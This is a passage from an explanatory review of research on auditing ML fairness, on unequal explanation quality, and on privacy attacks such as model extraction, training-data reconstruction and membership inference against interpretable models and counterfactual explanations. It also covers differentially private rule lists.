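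If a company hid half its racial gap on COMPAS, 50 check queries would raise the chance of detection from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. On HateDay, a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller language group made up only 8% of cases, the chance would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%. The initial gap was also only 0.008, so the company had few answers to change.

These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, not measured in simulated detection, and they may overstate the improvement. The formulas give a number of changed answers that would be enough for the company to pass reliably, but a smaller number might also work. In the COMPAS case, the calculation has the company remove its entire gap under the new protocol but only half of it in the ordinary audit. A company that changed fewer answers would run a greater risk of failing the fairness test, but the check queries would also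 be less likely to catch it.

**Access to the model.** In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of each auditor, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in estimating a parity gap. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

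To test whether an auditor could detect falsified answers, Goyal and colleagues had a simulated developer sometimes return the model's response to another input. They scored the auditor by the probability that it would rate a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the model's numerical scores and internal layers raised the average to about 0.7. The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. But the failure with yes-or-no answers fits the proof about single sources and suggests auditors should negotiate for either an independent source or access to the model's internals.

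### Who gets a good explanation

Even if a company is honest, its explanations may serve some groups better than others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), which Aïvodji co-wrote, gives the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but not for female patients, doctors will know to distrust the model's predictions only for men. Women would then get worse diagnoses, even though the model was equally flawed for everyone.

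They tested six methods that score the importance of each feature, including LIME and SHAP, on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. They compared the groups on several measures:

- **Fidelity:** whether the explanation identifies the features that really matter to the model.
- **Stability:** whether similar people get similar explanations.
- **Consistency:** whether the method gives the same person the same explanation each time.
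- **Sparsity:** how few features the explanation uses.

The study found a statistically significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 combinations (18.5%) of method, measure, model and dataset. Chance alone would produce about eight such results at the usual 5% level. At least one measure differed in 56% of the 36 settings. Fidelity and sparsity differed most often, while consistency differed in only one case. A difference in sparsity is not always a fault, since the model itself may use more features for one group. The study did not test whether these differences changed people's decisions.

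Hybrid models, which use readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest, raise a related problem. A hybrid model for predicting reoffending might have a few rules, such as one predicting that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, and send everyone else to a random forest. For people the rules cover, the explanation is the actual decision procedure, so there is no separate surrogate to fairwash, but everyone else still depends on post-hoc explanations.

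*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly groups share this benefit. Its "interpretability coverage disparity" is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people whose cases the rules decide. If the rules decided 70% of white defendants' cases and 40% of Black defendants' cases, the disparity would be 0.30. A parity gap would not reveal this disparity because it is calculated from the decisions, regardless of which part of the model made them.

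The researchers trained thousands of hybrid models with four methods, on COMPAS, Adult Income and a larger US employment dataset. They found substantial disparities by age, gender or race in nearly every setting. Some came close to 1, meaning one group almost always got a readable decision and another almost never did. Disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. On COMPAS, one method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups.

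Companies could reduce these disparities during training. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited the disparity to 0.05, it also fell substantially on new data, with little loss of accuracy. Parity gaps often narrowed too. The limit did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary, because equally accurate models still differed in which people they gave a readable decision.

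## What explanations reveal about models and training data

Readable rules let people see how a company decides their cases, but they also contain some information about the records used to train them. Aïvodji has studied this kind of leak since 2020, usually with Gambs and often with Ferry.

In their 2025 survey, Ferry and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attack. Model extraction copies a model, usually at the expense of the company that owns it. Reconstruction recovers all or part of the training data. Membership inference infers whether a particular person's record was in that data, which can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, anyone whose record was in the training data has had cancer.

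### Copying a model

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a person's profile that would have received the other decision. A lender might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned $42,000. She learns what she would need to change, and also more about the lender's model than she would from a refusal alone.

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between 0 and 100,000. Someone who sees only approvals and refusals can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. Narrowing it to one of 1,000 intervals of width 100 takes about ten answers, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The closest counterfactual is the cut-off itself, so a refused applicant who receives it learns the whole model from one explanation.

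Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study this risk in models with many attributes. They trained neural networks on three datasets and simulated an attacker who submitted profiles and received a decision and a counterfactual for each. The attacker then used the decisions and counterfactuals to train a surrogate copy of the model. The researchers judged the copy by its fidelity. For comparison, they trained other copies on decisions alone, with more queries.

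| Dataset | Fidelity with 1,000 queries and counterfactuals | Fidelity with decisions alone | Queries for decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94–95% | 81% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 92–94% | 71% or 85% | 1,192 |
| Default Credit | 98–99% | 89% | 4,948 |

The lower COMPAS figure is for an attacker who copied the network's design, and the higher one is for an attacker who tried five other designs and kept the best.

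The counterfactuals clearly helped, but the ordinary copies were a weak comparison. On Adult Income, the ordinary copy predicted real incomes with 76% accuracy, about what a model would score by predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. It had probably learned to do little more than give the most common answer. Counterfactuals prevent this problem because every query gives the attacker one example of each decision. A better-trained ordinary copy might have narrowed the gap.

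The attacker in these tests also had real profiles from the same dataset. On Adult Income, fidelity was still about 93% when the attacker knew only how common each attribute's values were. It fell to 84–86% when the attacker had to make up profiles at random. Aïvodji and colleagues doubted that companies could stop such attacks by monitoring queries, because a few hundred requests look like normal use and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

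More recent work gives exact limits for linear models, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of attributes is high enough. Such models are common in banking because regulators expect banks to explain their decisions. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that one counterfactual can be enough to recover the whole model.

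Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income plus twice their savings, in thousands of dollars, is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 has a total of 50. If the lender measures closeness by straight-line distance, her closest counterfactual has an income of 32 and savings of 14. The changes of 2 and 4 show that savings count twice as much as income, and the new total, 32 + 28 = 60, is the cut-off.

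The result depends on how the lender measures distance. If it adds up the changes to each attribute instead, the closest counterfactual raises savings to 15 and leaves income unchanged, so it does not show exactly how much income counts. For distances of this kind, the attacker needs at most one more counterfactual than there are attributes, or three in this example. Some lenders might add a safety margin so that a small change in the applicant's finances would not undo the approval. The attacker then also needs one yes-or-no answer for each counterfactual, which adds little difficulty.

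Otto and colleagues assume that every attribute can take any numerical value and that the lender always returns the exact closest counterfactual, so their proofs do not directly cover lenders that round their advice or use non-numerical attributes such as marital status.

### Rebuilding training records

A company that publishes a decision tree or rule list reveals the model itself, and an attacker can work backwards from it to the training data. Published trees often include the number of training records that ended up at each leaf (the end of a branch).

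Suppose a lender's records contain three yes-or-no attributes: whether the person owns a home, has missed a payment and has held the same job for two years. In a decision tree trained on these records, one leaf covers homeowners who have never missed a payment, and four training records reached it. The tree reduces the possible profiles for each of those four people from eight to two, because the leaf fixes two attributes and leaves only the job attribute open.

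Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, measure such leaks by the share of uncertainty that remains. If all the remaining possibilities are equally likely, the measure is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 m_i}{n\,\log_2 M},$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $M$ is the number of possible profiles and $m_i$ is the number still possible for person $i$. A value of 1 means that the model reveals nothing, and 0 means that the attacker can reconstruct every record. For the four people at the leaf, the value is $(4 \times 1)/(4 \times 3)$, or 1/3.

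Gambs and two co-authors had proposed a measure for decision trees in 2012, but it treated each attribute separately, which doesn't work for rule lists. Suppose a list first approves homeowners with a steady job and then refuses anyone else who has missed a payment. A person refused by the second rule has missed a payment and may own a home or have a steady job, but not both. A measure that treats each attribute separately can't account for that restriction. Counting whole profiles leaves three of the eight possible, for an uncertainty of 0.53, compared with 0.67 if the attacker knew only about the missed payment.

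The researchers used the new measure to compare two ways of building trees and rule lists on Adult Income and COMPAS. Greedy algorithms choose the split or rule that looks best at each step, while optimal ones search for the most accurate model of a given size. Optimal models often leaked less than greedy ones of the same accuracy, probably because greedy algorithms add splits that reveal something about the data without improving the predictions much. At the same size, however, the optimal models leaked more. A company that replaced a greedy tree with an optimal one would therefore reduce leakage only if the new tree were also smaller.

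The amount of information revealed also varies widely around the average. In one experiment on the Adult Income dataset, an optimal rule list removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people but more than 40% for the most exposed. A rule list reveals more about people whose records pass through many tests before reaching a decision. Ferry and colleagues left open whether some social groups are more exposed than others.

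The measure assumes an attacker who has only the model. Someone who also knew which profiles are common in the population could infer more. But the reconstructed profiles have no names attached, so the attacker would need other information to link them to people. Models that combine many trees can reveal much more. The 2025 survey describes later work by Ferry and others, not including Aïvodji, showing that the structure of a random forest's trees can reveal its entire training set.

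### When fairness gives an attribute away

A model can also leak an attribute it never uses to make decisions. Companies often need to know people's gender or race during training to check that a model is fair, even if the finished model doesn't use this information. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that knowing a model is fair can help an attacker recover it.

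Suppose an attacker has the model's decisions for 100 people in the training data and guesses that 50 are men and 50 are women. If the guesses were right, the model would have approved 30 men and 20 women, a parity gap of 0.20. If the company has announced that the gap is zero, some of the guesses must be wrong. The attacker has to change at least ten of them to close the gap, starting with the least certain.

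This correction improved the guesses in tests on three datasets, with two methods for training fair models and four definitions of fairness. Keeping the parity gap secret gave little protection, because the attacker could estimate it. Fairness requirements can also be public, such as the "80 percent rule" that US employment regulators use to compare groups' selection rates.

### Finding out who was in the data

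Earlier membership attacks on counterfactuals relied on the distance between a person and their counterfactual. Training can move the point where a model's decision changes further from the people in the training data, so an unusually large distance suggests that the person was in that data. The attacker has to query the model and train several imitations of it to judge which distances are unusual, and a company can make this harder by limiting queries.

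In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Babaei, Wang and four colleagues, including Aïvodji and Gambs, removed the need to query the model. Their attacker has no access to the model, only counterfactuals that other people received and 500 reference records from the same population. The attack treats the counterfactuals as if they were synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and combines six existing tests, most of which check whether the counterfactuals cluster unusually closely around the person in question.

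They scored the attack by the probability that it would rank a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS, depending on how the company generated its counterfactuals. It scored 0.49 to 0.53 on the other three datasets, which covered income and home loans. It beat the older distance attack in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the older attack was mostly no better than guessing.

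Even on COMPAS, the attacker could rarely be confident about any one person. An attacker willing to wrongly flag 10% of non-members could identify between 18% and 34% of members, but one willing to wrongly flag only 1% could identify at most 3%. The study therefore shows that counterfactuals alone can reveal membership, but not that they usually do.

Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are the most vulnerable, especially those that borrow values from real training records. Their results only partly support this. The highest score, 0.69, came from a method that adjusts the applicant's own values and produced no exact copies of training records. Another method returned a real training record as the counterfactual, yet the attack on it scored no more than 0.53 outside COMPAS. A company that returns real records is disclosing them, so there can be a serious leak even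 when the average attack score is near random. Babaei and colleagues also warn that a failed attack does not guarantee privacy.

Attackers with more access may succeed more often. *XposedMIA* (2026), which extends membership inference to counterfactual images, describes an earlier attack on a dataset of brain recordings. Adding counterfactuals raised that attack's success rate from about 58% to 77%, but the attacker had to train imitation models.

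Babaei and colleagues suggest that a company could protect its training data by giving all refused applicants the same few typical examples of approved profiles, though an applicant would then learn less about her own case. They also suggest differential privacy.

### Private rule lists

A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability that it produces any given model. It achieves this by adding random noise. A number called epsilon limits how much the probability can change, and smaller values give stronger protection.

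Noise can ruin a rule list. A greedy algorithm chooses each rule by its Gini impurity, a score for how mixed the outcomes are among the people the rule catches and those it leaves. In the worst case, one person can change this score by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and standard methods add enough noise to hide a change of that size. But the worst case arises only when almost nobody is left to classify. With $n$ people left, one person can change the score by at most

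$$\frac{2n}{(n+1)^2},$$

which is about 0.002 for 1,000 people. An algorithm can't simply use this smaller figure, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself leak information. Ly, Ferry and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists*, a paper on which Aïvodji is the last author, worked out a safe version that changes only gradually as people join or leave the data. Their algorithm can therefore add much less noise when many people remain.

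The cost in accuracy was small on the two larger datasets. These results are for an epsilon of 10:

| Dataset | People | Accuracy of ordinary rule list | Accuracy of private rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 71.1% | 68.3% |

However, an epsilon of 10 is a weak guarantee. It allows one person's record to change the probability of producing a given model by a factor of about 22,000. At an epsilon of 1, which Ly and colleagues call reasonable, the factor is 2.7, and the loss of accuracy on Adult Income was still less than half a percentage point.

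Privacy also changed which features appeared most important in the rule lists. On Adult Income, the private list shared on average 68% of its seven most important features with the ordinary one at an epsilon of 10, and 54% at an epsilon of 1. With older methods, the overlap was only about 31%. A reader of a private list might therefore get a rather different idea of what matters in the data, even though the list is almost as accurate as the ordinary one.

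Differential privacy added little practical protection against membership inference, because ordinary rule lists were already hard to attack. A list of five rules sorts everyone into a handful of groups, so one person's record is hard to detect. The ordinary lists' vulnerability was between 0.502 and 0.524, where 0.5 means that an attacker can only guess. The largest reduction was on the German Credit dataset, from 0.524 to 0.516. However, a list that resists membership inference can still help an attacker narrow down the profiles in its training data, and differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person.

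### Conflicts between privacy, fairness and interpretability

Ferry and colleagues' survey outlines the proof that differential privacy can't be combined with a strict guarantee of fairness. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, any model the training algorithm might produce from one dataset must also be a possible result from every other dataset. A model that treats two groups equally in one dataset may treat them very unequally in another, and only models that give everyone the same answer are fair on every dataset.

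Algorithms can avoid this problem by guaranteeing a fair model with high probability instead of certainty. But privacy and fairness still conflict in practice. A fair model has to fit small groups well, which gives each of their members more influence on it and makes them easier to identify. Adding noise for privacy reduces that influence, but often lowers accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. The noise can also make explanations less useful for finding discrimination against minorities. These effects are not inevitable, and one proof in the survey shows that the loss of fairness shrinks as the training set grows.

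Interpretable models make bias and privacy problems easier to spot, but simplifying a model can make it less fair, and the model's structure reveals some information about its training data. Fairness constraints sometimes prevent a model from becoming too complex.

Protecting privacy can also hinder an audit. The survey's example is the Apple Card, whose algorithm left out gender partly to protect privacy. But auditors may not need exact records of gender. The survey cites work showing that they can run statistically sound fairness tests on differentially private group labels if they account for the added noise.

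For example, a lender could store each customer's gender with a one-in-four chance of error. If it had equal numbers of men and women and a true parity gap of 0.20, the gap in the noisy records would be about 0.10. An auditor who knew the error rate could double that figure to estimate the true gap, but couldn't trust the gender on any individual record. Doubling the figure also doubles its sampling error, so the auditor would need data on more customers.
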